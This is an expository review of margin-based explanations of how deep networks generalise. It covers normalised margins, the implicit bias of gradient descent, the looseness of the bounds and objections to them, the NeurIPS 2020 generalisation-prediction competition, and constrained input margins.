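Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on an AlexNet without normalisation or regularisation, trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 on every dataset. During training, the product of spectral norms rose together with the generalisation gap, for both true and random labels, whereas the length of the weight vector did not track the gap. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this later growth.

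They then divided each training example's margin by $R\,\|X\|/n$ and compared the resulting distributions. These normalised margins separated true from random labels on CIFAR-10 and also reflected how hard a dataset is. MNIST, the easier dataset, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10, but when both datasets had random labels, MNIST's were slightly smaller. The distributions stabilised during training even though the weights kept growing, and weight decay did not visibly change them.

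The CIFAR-100 comparison fits less well, because the normalised margins looked about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. But in Keskar and colleagues' experiments, an AlexNet-type network classified about half of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, while a network trained on random labels does no better than chance. Bartlett and colleagues also varied the data and kept the architecture fixed, so their experiment does not show that normalised margins can rank different networks trained on the same images. A later experiment that directly changed the margins reversed the AlexNet pattern.

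### Why training widens normalised margins

The bound would be of little use if training produced networks with small normalised margins. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training avoids this, and theorems about gradient descent have since resolved part of the problem.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers without weight decay, on data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly. The loss must decay exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does, and the learning rate must be small enough. After $t$ steps, the weights are then

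$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the one with the widest normalised margin, wherever training starts.

Each example's influence on the weight update is roughly proportional to $e^{-q}$, where $q$ is its output margin. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2 when $w$ has length 1, the one with the smaller margin has 2.7 times as much influence as the other. When $w$ has length 10, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is 22,000. As $w$ grows, eventually only the examples nearest the boundary still affect its direction.

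The convergence is very slow. The training loss falls as $1/t$, but the shortfall from the widest margin shrinks only as $1/\log t$, so halving it takes the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training on after the error has reached zero can still help. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs:

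| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell, because growing logits raise the loss on each misclassified image. The pattern fits the theory, but the table does not include the margin, and most of the improvement came before the training error reached zero. From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, the validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

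For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues' proof covers only special cases, such as training a single layer after the ReLUs have stopped switching on and off. Lyu and Li treat all the layers together. They assume the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Convolutional ReLU networks without biases satisfy this. They also assume that the loss has an exponential tail and that the training loss at some point gets low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Their results for ReLU networks assume infinitely small steps, while their results for ordinary gradient descent require smooth activation functions.

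Under these assumptions, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases after that point:

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{-\log\sum_ie^{-q_i}}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The numerator is close to the smallest margin. For three examples with margins 3, 4 and 5, it is 2.59. If the weights of a two-layer network double, the margins quadruple to 12, 16 and 20 and the numerator becomes 11.98, so the gap between the numerator and the smallest margin shrinks as the weights grow. The proof splits each change in the weights into a change in length and a change in direction, and shows that $\tilde\gamma$ rises whenever the direction changes.

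The result is weaker than in the linear case. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the widest normalised margin, but for a deep network these conditions do not guarantee that margin. Lyu and Li note that one can easily construct examples in which gradient descent does not reach it. The theorem also makes no assumption about where the labels come from, so a network that has fitted random labels also widens its normalised margin as training continues. The theory does not determine how wide the margin can get for a given set of labels.

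In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, a convolutional network's normalised margin kept growing but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012. The margin also grew in networks with biases, which the theory does not cover.

The margin that training increases also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam fitted a simple dataset perfectly without converging to the direction that gradient descent prefers. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends Lyu and Li's two main results to Adam, to Muon (an optimiser that normalises the update to each weight matrix as a whole) and to a broader family of methods called normalised steepest descent. These methods increase margins that are normalised by other norms of the weights. The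 proofs apply only to smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Bounds far above the real error

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Bounds for deep networks are usually far above 1. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) evaluated several of them for convolutional networks with 6 and 11 layers, and all exceeded 1. The smallest were those that depend mainly on the number of weights, although norm-based bounds were supposed to improve on them. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a bound based on the path norm was also above 1, even when computed optimistically. The path norm adds up the products of absolute weights along all paths through the network.

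Part of the looseness comes from treating a convolutional layer as an ordinary matrix. Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, derived a bound that uses the norm of the filters instead of that of the much larger matrix that repeats them at every position. For a network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, their bound was orders of magnitude smaller than bounds for fully connected networks, but still above 1.

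### Nagarajan and Kolter's objection

Besides being loose, the bounds can grow with the size of the training set while the test error falls, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer, fully connected networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Four times as much data therefore reduced the test error by 45% and multiplied the bounds by at least 2.6. The mismatch was smaller with larger batches.

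Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds, which limits the difference between training and test error for all the classifiers in a set at once. Shrinking the set can tighten such a bound, so they considered the smallest useful set, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on typical training sets. They proved that uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even for this set.

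Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part, which is random in $D$ dimensions and has a length of about $\sqrt{32}$. One pass of gradient steps from zero gives the weights $2nu$ for the signal and $\sum_iy_iz_i$ for the noise, where $z_i$ is the noise in training example $i$. If $D$ is much larger than $n$, the output margins are approximately as follows:

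| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier is right on nearly all new examples but wrong on every training example once its noise is reversed. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is as likely a sample as the original. Uniform convergence requires each classifier's error on every typical sample to be close to its test error. Here the error on the reversed set is 100% and the test error is nearly zero, so the bound is close to 1. The linear margin bound from the start of this section also fails. The weights have length $6\sqrt n$, so that bound is about 1.9 for any number of examples.

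Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The network generalised well, with test error falling as $n^{-0.5}$. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training points, which rarely affect new examples.

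The argument applies to two-sided bounds on the difference between training and test error. Existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes in these examples, give such bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this caveat. The examples are artificial, and the MNIST networks had no convolutional layers. The results undermine the proofs that connect margins to test error more than the idea that wide margins help.

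### Breiman's dilemma

A different objection comes from boosting, which combines many simple classifiers by weighted vote. Its test error often keeps falling after the training error has reached zero, and in 1998 Schapire and colleagues attributed this to growing margins. As *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) recounts, Breiman then designed an algorithm, Arc-GV, that provably maximises the smallest margin. He concluded that "the theory is in disarray" because Arc-GV achieved better margins overall than AdaBoost, the standard algorithm, but had a higher test error.

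Defenders of the margin account replied that the smallest margin is the wrong quantity to use. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) proves a bound that depends on the whole distribution of margins and is sharper than Breiman's bound, which is based on the smallest margin. This does not fully explain Breiman's experiment, in which the other margins had improved too. Margin theory predicts better generalisation from larger margins only if everything else is equal, but two algorithms may build classifiers of different complexity.

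Zhu and colleagues found the same dilemma in convolutional networks. They trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 10% of the labels, and tracked the spectrally normalised margins. With 50 channels per layer (92,610 weights), test error began to rise after about 10 epochs. Large margins began to shrink at about the same time, while small margins kept growing, because the network could increase its smallest margins only by reducing its largest ones. The share of training images with a normalised margin below 9.8 therefore followed the test error closely enough to be used to decide when to stop training.

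With 400 channels (5.8 million weights), the test error again rose, but both small and large margins improved throughout, so the overfitting did not show up in the margins. Zhu and colleagues explain that their bound treats the complexity of the family of normalised networks as constant, which is reasonable only if the networks are not too flexible for the data.

Even the successful prediction relied on the test data, because the threshold of 9.8 was the one that correlated best with test error. The results for the wide network are also mixed. In another example with 400 channels, the margin below which 95% of the training images fell did track two separate dips in the test error. Still, generalisation most needs explaining in networks with millions of weights, and their margins can generally improve while test error rises.

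### A unified PAC-Bayes treatment

Recent work has tried to tighten the bounds by using the structure of the network. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, start from the PAC-Bayes derivation of a spectral bound. This derivation adds random noise to the weights, small enough that with probability at least one half no logit changes by more than $\gamma/4$. When this holds, the noise cannot reverse a margin of $\gamma$, so the guarantee for the noisy network carries over to the trained one.

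Earlier proofs gave every weight the same amount of noise. Yi and colleagues let it vary by direction. They describe the effect of the noise $u$ on the outputs by a sensitivity matrix $A$, chosen so that no logit changes by more than $\|Au\|$. Minimising an upper bound on the KL term gives noise with a covariance proportional to

$$\left(I+\frac{16\kappa\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\right)^{-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant of about 4. Directions that strongly affect the output get little noise, and the others get more. The resulting bounds have the form

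$$\text{test error}\le\hat L_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2\,C\,\Phi}{\gamma^2n}}\right),\qquad\Phi=\prod_l\|W_l\|_\sigma^2\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, and a small logarithmic term is left out. The factor $C$ depends on the assumed structure. In the table, $h$ is the width of the layers, $K$ the number of classes and $k$ the filter size.

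| Assumed structure | $C$ | Change to $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise for every weight (earlier bound) | $L^2h\ln(Lh)$ | none |
| Diagonal sensitivity matrix | $L^2h^2$ | none |
| Only $K$ directions per layer affect the output | $L^2K$ | none |
| Convolution without wrap-around at the edges | $L^2k$ | uses norms of the filters |

For ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, replacing $h\ln(Lh)$ by $K$ makes the main term about 30 times smaller. For wide networks, the diagonal version is looser than the earlier bound. Yi and colleagues point out that the tighter versions are valid only if the architecture has the assumed structure. Otherwise, one has to use the diagonal version.

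Their bound for residual networks replaces each spectral norm with the norm plus one, which makes the bound larger for the same weights. With ten layers of spectral norm 1, $\Phi$ becomes about 262,000 times as large. They present the bound as an explanation of why residual networks generalise well, but this explanation works only if the residual layers have much smaller weights than ordinary ones.

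Yi and colleagues compare the formulas for the bounds but give no values for trained networks in their main analysis, so it is unclear whether any of the bounds falls below 1 in practice. All the bounds still contain a product of norms over the layers, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments the product of spectral norms grew as the training set got larger, while the test error fell.

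## Predicting test accuracy from the distance to the decision boundary

Bartlett and colleagues' normalised margins divide the lead of the correct logit by norms of the weights. A more direct approach is to measure an image's input margin, the distance from a training image to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes. A hidden margin is the same kind of distance measured between activations at an inner layer, with the earlier layers treated as a fixed representation of the image and the later layers as the classifier.

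### Estimating the distance

Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is intractable for a deep network, because the boundary is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions. Researchers therefore usually assume that the logits change linearly around the image. Let $f_i$ be the logit of the correct class, $f_j$ the largest other logit, and $g=f_i-f_j$ the lead of the correct class. For a small move $\delta$,

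$$g(x+\delta)\approx g(x)+\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta .$$

The boundary is where the lead reaches zero. The lead falls fastest in the direction opposite to the gradient, by $\|\nabla g\|$ per unit of distance, so the shortest move to the boundary has length

$$d(x)=\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|} .$$

The numerator is the output margin. For a hidden margin, the activations at the chosen layer take the place of $x$.

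Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the lead of "cat" over "dog" is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1$. At (1, 1) the lead is 3 and the gradient is (1, 3), which has length 3.16, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 3/3.16 = 0.95. This estimate is exact, because moving that far against the gradient leads to (0.7, 0.1), where the lead is zero. At (2, 0.1) the lead is 1.3 and the estimate is 0.41, but the true distance is 1.005. The estimate is too small because it is calculated as if lowering the second pixel always reduced the lead, but the ReLU stops this once the pixel falls below zero.

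In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) compared the estimate on real networks with an iterative search that reaches the boundary. The estimate was accurate for images close to the boundary and less reliable for images further away, where it could be too large or too small.

Rescaling neighbouring layers can change hidden margins, as it can ordinary sharpness, without changing any prediction, because distances between activations scale with the activations. The usual remedy is to divide each distance by the square root of the activations' total variance. For two images with activations (1, 0) and (3, 4), the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 4, so the divisor is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. If the activations grow tenfold, the distances and the divisor do too, so their ratio stays the same.

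### Predicting the gap from many margins at once

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used these distances to predict the generalisation gap as a number. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the margin of every correctly classified training image at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers.
2. Divide the margins at each layer by the square root of the total variance there.
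3. Summarise each layer's margins by five numbers, namely the median, the two quartiles and the two "fences" that mark the usual range of values in a box plot.
4. Take the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the gap from them.

With the logarithms, the prediction depends on products of the margin statistics instead of sums.

They trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 ResNets with 32 layers on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets of the same depth on CIFAR-100. The networks differed in settings such as width, normalisation, weight decay and data augmentation. The generalisation gap ranged from 1% to 35% in the nine-layer networks, from 6% to 13.5% in the CIFAR-10 ResNets and from 1% to 75% in the CIFAR-100 ResNets.

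They tested the regression by fitting it to 90% of the networks and predicting the gaps of the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. The table gives the average $R^2$ on the held-out networks. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average gap.

| Margins used | Plain networks, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
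|---|---|---|---|
| Input and three hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same, without dividing by the variance | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| The same, without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Input only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Output margins with Bartlett and colleagues' normalisation | 0.70 | not computed | not computed |

Using several layers helped most for the CIFAR-10 ResNets, where the input margins alone predicted almost nothing. Normalisation added only 0.02 to 0.07. A single regression on all the networks reached 0.93, so roughly the same coefficients worked for both architectures and both datasets.

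These predictions are strong, but they do not show that wide margins lead to good generalisation. The regression is fitted to networks whose gaps are already known, and it can give any statistic a positive or negative weight. For the CIFAR-100 networks, a larger upper fence at the first hidden layer raised the predicted gap if the other statistics stayed the same. Single coefficients are hard to interpret because the statistics are closely related, but the regression clearly does not just predict smaller gaps for wider margins. Some of the small gaps also came from poor networks, because Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues used heavy weight decay to lower the training accuracy of some of them.

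### The 2020 competition

A measure that ranks networks without a fitted regression would be stronger evidence. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) set out the rules of a public contest to find one. Participants submitted a program that received a trained network and its training images and returned one number that was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger gap. The program did not receive the test images or the training settings.

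The contest used 550 networks without shortcut connections, divided into eight groups called tasks. All had a training accuracy of at least 99%, so ranking them by generalisation gap was nearly the same as ranking them by test error. The Network in Network architecture in the table places 1×1 filters between larger ones and averages each final feature map over all positions.

| Task | Architecture | Images | Networks | Test accuracy |
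|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 66.8–86.3% |
| 2 | Network in Network | SVHN (house numbers) | 54 | 70.3–95.1% |
| 4 | Fully convolutional, with batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 96 | 53.9–67.9% |
| 5 | Fully convolutional, without batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 64 | 25.3–66.7% |
| 6 | Network in Network | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58.4–73.9% |
| 7 | Network in Network | Oxford Pets | 48 | 44.8–51.8% |
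| 8 | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90.4–93.6% |
| 9 | Network in Network | CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84.4–93.1% |

Participants could download Tasks 1 and 2, and a public leaderboard showed their scores on Tasks 4 and 5 (there was no Task 3). Tasks 6 to 9 stayed private and decided the result.

The score measures how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap. For each pair of networks, let $V_g$ record which has the larger gap and $V_\mu$ which has the larger value of the measure. Their mutual information is

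$$I=\sum_{V_g,V_\mu}p(V_g,V_\mu)\log\frac{p(V_g,V_\mu)}{p(V_g)\,p(V_\mu)} .$$

Dividing by the entropy of $V_g$ puts the result between 0 and 1. If a measure ranks a share $q$ of the pairs correctly and each order is equally common, the result is

$$1+q\log_2q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This is 0 for $q=0.5$, 0.19 for $q=0.75$ and 0.53 for $q=0.9$, while Kendall's tau would be 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Scores therefore look low compared with rank correlations. They also ignore direction, so a measure that ranks 90% of the pairs in the wrong order also gets 0.53.

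To guard against measures that merely reveal a training setting, the organisers also computed the information within groups of networks that shared one or more settings, averaged it over the groups, and kept the lowest average over all choices of settings. A measure that detected only depth would score near zero, because it could not distinguish between networks of equal depth. The final score was the average over tasks, which researchers usually multiply by 100. The organisers derived this procedure from a method for inferring causes, but it can rule out only the settings that they varied across networks and held fixed within groups.

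The winning team, Natekar and Sharma, multiplied the Davies–Bouldin index by the network's accuracy on artificial images, each made by averaging two training images of the same class. The index compares how spread out each class is in the activations with how far apart the classes are. The product scored 22.9 on the private tasks, which by the formula above would correspond to ranking about 77% of the pairs correctly.

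The same team also submitted hidden margins computed on blended training examples. According to Mouton, their score averaged 31.6 on the four tasks available during development but only 13.9 on the private ones. The runners-up measured how robust networks were to altered training images, and their score fell from 39.0 to 10.2. The organisers later explained that such alterations suit some datasets better than others. The best later score Mouton found was about 24, barely above the winner's. It came from *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), which measures how accuracy changes as training images are blended more strongly.

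### Margins on the competition's networks

Mouton retested the regression of Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues on these networks, fitting it to two thirds of the networks in each task and predicting the test accuracy of the rest. With all five statistics per hidden layer, $R^2$ was above 0.9 on Tasks 1, 2 and 4, but −0.85 on Task 5 and −0.27 on Task 7. The poor results were partly due to overfitting, since some tasks had few networks for so many coefficients. With only two statistics per layer, $R^2$ rose to 0.63 on Task 5 and 0.67 on Task 9, but was still only 0.38 on Task 7 and 0.30 on Task 8. Test accuracy differs little between the networks in those two tasks, so there is little variation to explain.

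Without a regression, a researcher must choose which hidden layer to measure. Mouton ranked the networks by their average margin and computed tau between this ranking and test accuracy. On Task 4, tau was 0.80 for the first hidden layer and 0.11 for the last, but on Task 1 it was 0.58 and 0.83. The first layer had the highest average tau, 0.51, but a researcher cannot tell in advance which layer will work for a new set of networks.

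Input margins avoid this choice, and they need no normalisation because all the networks in a task receive the same images. However, they predicted poorly, with an average tau of 0.24. Among networks in Task 9 that differed only in batch size, tau averaged −0.875, so the network with the wider margins nearly always had the lower test accuracy.

The distance to the nearest decision boundary is apparently a poor guide to test accuracy, even when it is measured accurately. When Mouton replaced the first-order estimate with the iterative search, the average tau for input margins was 0.26 or 0.19, depending on the step size, compared with 0.53 or 0.52 for hidden margins at the first layer.

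### Why the nearest boundary can be irrelevant

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, attribute the failure to the fact that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images do not vary. In MNIST, for example, the pixels at the border are black in every training image. A search can reach a boundary by brightening them, but a test image is very unlikely to have bright border pixels.

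An example with two inputs shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a pen stroke and $x_2$ the brightness of a border pixel that is zero in all images, and consider the image (3, 0).

| Network | Lead of the correct class | Nearest boundary in any direction | Nearest boundary along $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1+10x_2$ | 0.30 | 3 |
| B | $x_1-1+x_2$ | 1.41 | 2 |

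Network A has a larger margin along the stroke, where real images vary. Network B seems safer by its plain input margin, but that margin also counts changes in the border pixel, which do not occur in real images.

Mouton and colleagues therefore restrict the search to the directions in which the training images vary most, which principal component analysis finds. These principal components are the eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If the rows of a matrix $P$ are the first $m$ components, each of length one, the permitted moves have the form $P^\top\beta$ for some coefficients $\beta$. Such a move changes the lead by about $(P\nabla g)\cdot\beta$ and has the same length as $\beta$, so the estimated distance becomes

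$$d(x)=\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x))\|} .$$

In the example, $P=(1,0)$ removes the border pixel from the gradient and gives distances of 3 and 2. The constrained margin is never smaller than the plain estimate, because projecting the gradient cannot lengthen it.

### The constrained-margin algorithm

The linear estimate becomes less accurate over the longer distances that this search involves. Mouton and colleagues therefore apply it repeatedly, in a modified version of DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small changes that fool a network. For each correctly classified image, the procedure is:

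1. Estimate the constrained distance to the boundary with every other class, and pick the nearest.
2. Move a quarter of that distance towards the boundary, within the permitted directions.
3. Reset any pixel that has left the range of values in the dataset to the edge of that range.
4. Recompute the logits and gradients at the new point and repeat, for at most 100 rounds, until the total distance from the original image changes by less than 0.01 or the lead stops shrinking.

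The measure averages the distance over 5,000 training images, or over all of them in the two smaller datasets. Computing it takes one to two minutes per network. To choose the number of components, Mouton and colleagues plot how much of the variance each explains and find the point where the curve flattens. They chose 3 components for SVHN and Oxford Pets, 4 for Fashion-MNIST, 5 for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and 8 for Oxford Flowers. For CIFAR-10, the search therefore covers only 5 dimensions of a 3,072-dimensional input space.

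The table gives Kendall's tau between the average margin and test accuracy. The input and hidden margins use the first-order estimate.

| Task | Images | Constrained margin | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Hidden margin, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
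| 5 | CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Constrained margins did best on six of the eight tasks. Their average competition score on the private tasks was 27.0, higher than the winning entry's. Mouton and colleagues developed the method using only Tasks 1 to 5, so the private tasks are a fair test. Iteration improved the results for constrained margins, although it had not helped plain input margins. With only the first-order estimate, the average tau for constrained margins was 0.58.

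Two further experiments support the explanation. When Mouton and colleagues measured distances along later groups of ten components, which account for less of the variation among images, the correlation gradually declined and became negative on Task 1. When they enlarged the set of permitted directions to cover the whole input space, tau fell to the level obtained with plain input margins.

Task 5 does not fit this pattern. Its networks differ from those in Task 4 only in lacking batch normalisation, yet tau was 0.23, compared with 0.67 on Task 4. Adding components improved the result instead of weakening it, but tau reached only about 0.4 with 270 components. No single training setting explained the weak results on Tasks 5 and 7.

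Even where the method works well, the relationship between margin and test accuracy can depend on depth. In Task 1, networks with two and with six convolutional layers each show a clear relationship, but the two relationships differ. A wider constrained margin is therefore better evidence of higher accuracy when the networks have the same depth. Mouton and colleagues report never seeing a network with a very large margin and very poor accuracy for its task, or the reverse. They suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help, though it does not fully determine accuracy.

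### The area under the margin distribution

An average over images may hide differences in how the margins are distributed. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) studied this distribution using output margins divided by the norms of the layers. They sorted the training images by margin, plotted the margins in that order, and measured the area under the curve. Without a cutoff, this area is the sum of the margins. For four images with margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it is 1.2, or four times the average.

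They trained 100 small convolutional networks to distinguish cars from birds in CIFAR-10, varying only the spread of the random initial weights. When they sorted the networks into groups of ten, groups with a larger area had lower test error. Networks with more images within 0.01 of the smallest margin tended to have higher test error. Both results are averages over groups, so they don't show how well the measure ranks individual networks, and the experiment involved one architecture and one varied setting.

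Banburski and colleagues found that the margins of all training images were larger with true labels than with random labels. When they divided the range of the 100 smallest margins into ten equal intervals, the lowest interval contained one image with true labels and 14 with random labels.

In one experiment, training continued after the training error had reached zero, while the training set was gradually reduced from 50,000 images to the 200 with the smallest margins. This did not reduce the test accuracy of a well-performing network, which fits the theory that images close to the boundary dominate late training. But the images with the smallest margins differed between training runs, so a small margin reflects the relation between an image and a particular network more than the image itself.

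### Distances in particular directions

A constrained margin looks for the nearest boundary within a few directions. *Neural Expansion* (2026) instead treats each direction separately. Its "generalization interval" is the distance one can move from a training image in a given direction $v$ before the network stops giving the correct answer. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the image, the interval is at least

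$$\frac{q-\epsilon}{\|Jv\|_1},$$

where $q$ is the output margin, $\epsilon$ bounds the error of the linear approximation and the denominator is an $\ell_1$ norm. The bound is large wherever the logits respond weakly to movement. For network A above, the distance to the boundary is 0.3 along the border pixel and 3 along the stroke, so no single number describes the room around the image.

Trained networks are insensitive to most directions. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, only about 10 to 15 of the 3,072 directions had a substantial effect on the activations entering the last layer. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the average interval grew from about 7 after one epoch to 11.5 after 50. The intervals became longer in the insensitive directions and shorter in the sensitive ones.

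*Neural Expansion* explains generalisation by proposing that a test image gets its label because it lies within the intervals of training images of that class. The average interval and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 across the epochs of training on MNIST, but this is weak evidence because many quantities rise steadily while a network learns. The intervals also covered test images that the networks misclassified, so they are a better guide to which answer a network gives than to whether the answer is right. However, coverage was over 80% for networks trained on true labels and only 17% to 24% for those trained on random labels.

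A small intervention also links longer intervals to higher test accuracy. An extra loss that rewarded correct answers on altered training images raised the test accuracy of a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST from 85.3% to 86.4% and the average interval from 2.01 to 2.04. Rewarding confident wrong answers on such images lowered test accuracy to 77.9% and the average interval to 1.49. But rewarding correct answers on altered images is close to ordinary data augmentation, and rewarding wrong ones teaches the network to make mistakes near its training images, so either could change test accuracy for reasons other than the length of the intervals.

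## Experiments that change the margin directly

Ordinary training does not directly control the normalised margin. When a network with wider margins also has lower test error, as in Bartlett and colleagues' AlexNet experiment, a third factor may be responsible for both. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by setting the margins directly and then measuring test accuracy.

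### Setting the margin of every training image

Their recipe has three steps:

1. Rescale every training image to length $\sqrt{d_0}$, where $d_0$ is the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its length becomes 28.
2. Train with a squared error whose target is $\alpha$ for the correct logit and 0 for the others. With $\alpha=0.5$, the targets for a picture of a cat are 0.5 (cat), 0 (dog) and 0 (ship), so a perfect fit gives an output margin of 0.5.
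3. After each training step, rescale the weights of every layer to a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{d_l}$, where $d_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$.

Their version of the Frobenius-normalised margin also takes account of the layers' widths and the image's length. For an image $x$ with output margin $\gamma$ and a network with $L$ layers, it is

$$\bar\gamma=\gamma\left(\frac{\sqrt{d_0}}{\|x\|}\right)\left(\frac{\sqrt{d_1}}{\|W_1\|_F}\right)\cdots\left(\frac{\sqrt{d_L}}{\|W_L\|_F}\right).$$

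The first and third steps make every factor after $\gamma$ equal to 1, so once the loss reaches zero, the normalised margin is exactly $\alpha$, which the experimenter can choose freely.

The recipe controls the spectrally normalised margin only loosely, because in a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 units, the spectral norm can be anywhere from 1/71 of the Frobenius norm to equal to it.

### Wider margins on random labels than on true ones

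Farhang and colleagues first trained five-layer, fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with true or random labels. They set a larger target output margin for the random labels than for the true ones, then compared the spectrally normalised margins after training.

| Weights | Target, true labels | Target, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Larger normalised margins |
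|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to grow | 1 | 10 | 81% | 8.3% | true labels |
| Fixed Frobenius norms | 1 | 100 | 81% | 10% | random labels |

The first row reproduces Bartlett and colleagues' result. (Farhang and colleagues give the accuracy of its true-label network as 81% in the main text and 88% in the appendix.) The random-label network had output margins about ten times as large as the true-label network's, but its weights grew so much that its normalised margins were smaller. In the second row the weights could not grow like this, and the order of the normalised margins reversed.

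This result is consistent with the spectral bound but shows that the bound is useless for these networks. The random-label network has an error of about 90%, so with high probability its bound is at least about that large. The true-label network has smaller normalised margins, so its bound is even larger, although its error is only 19%.

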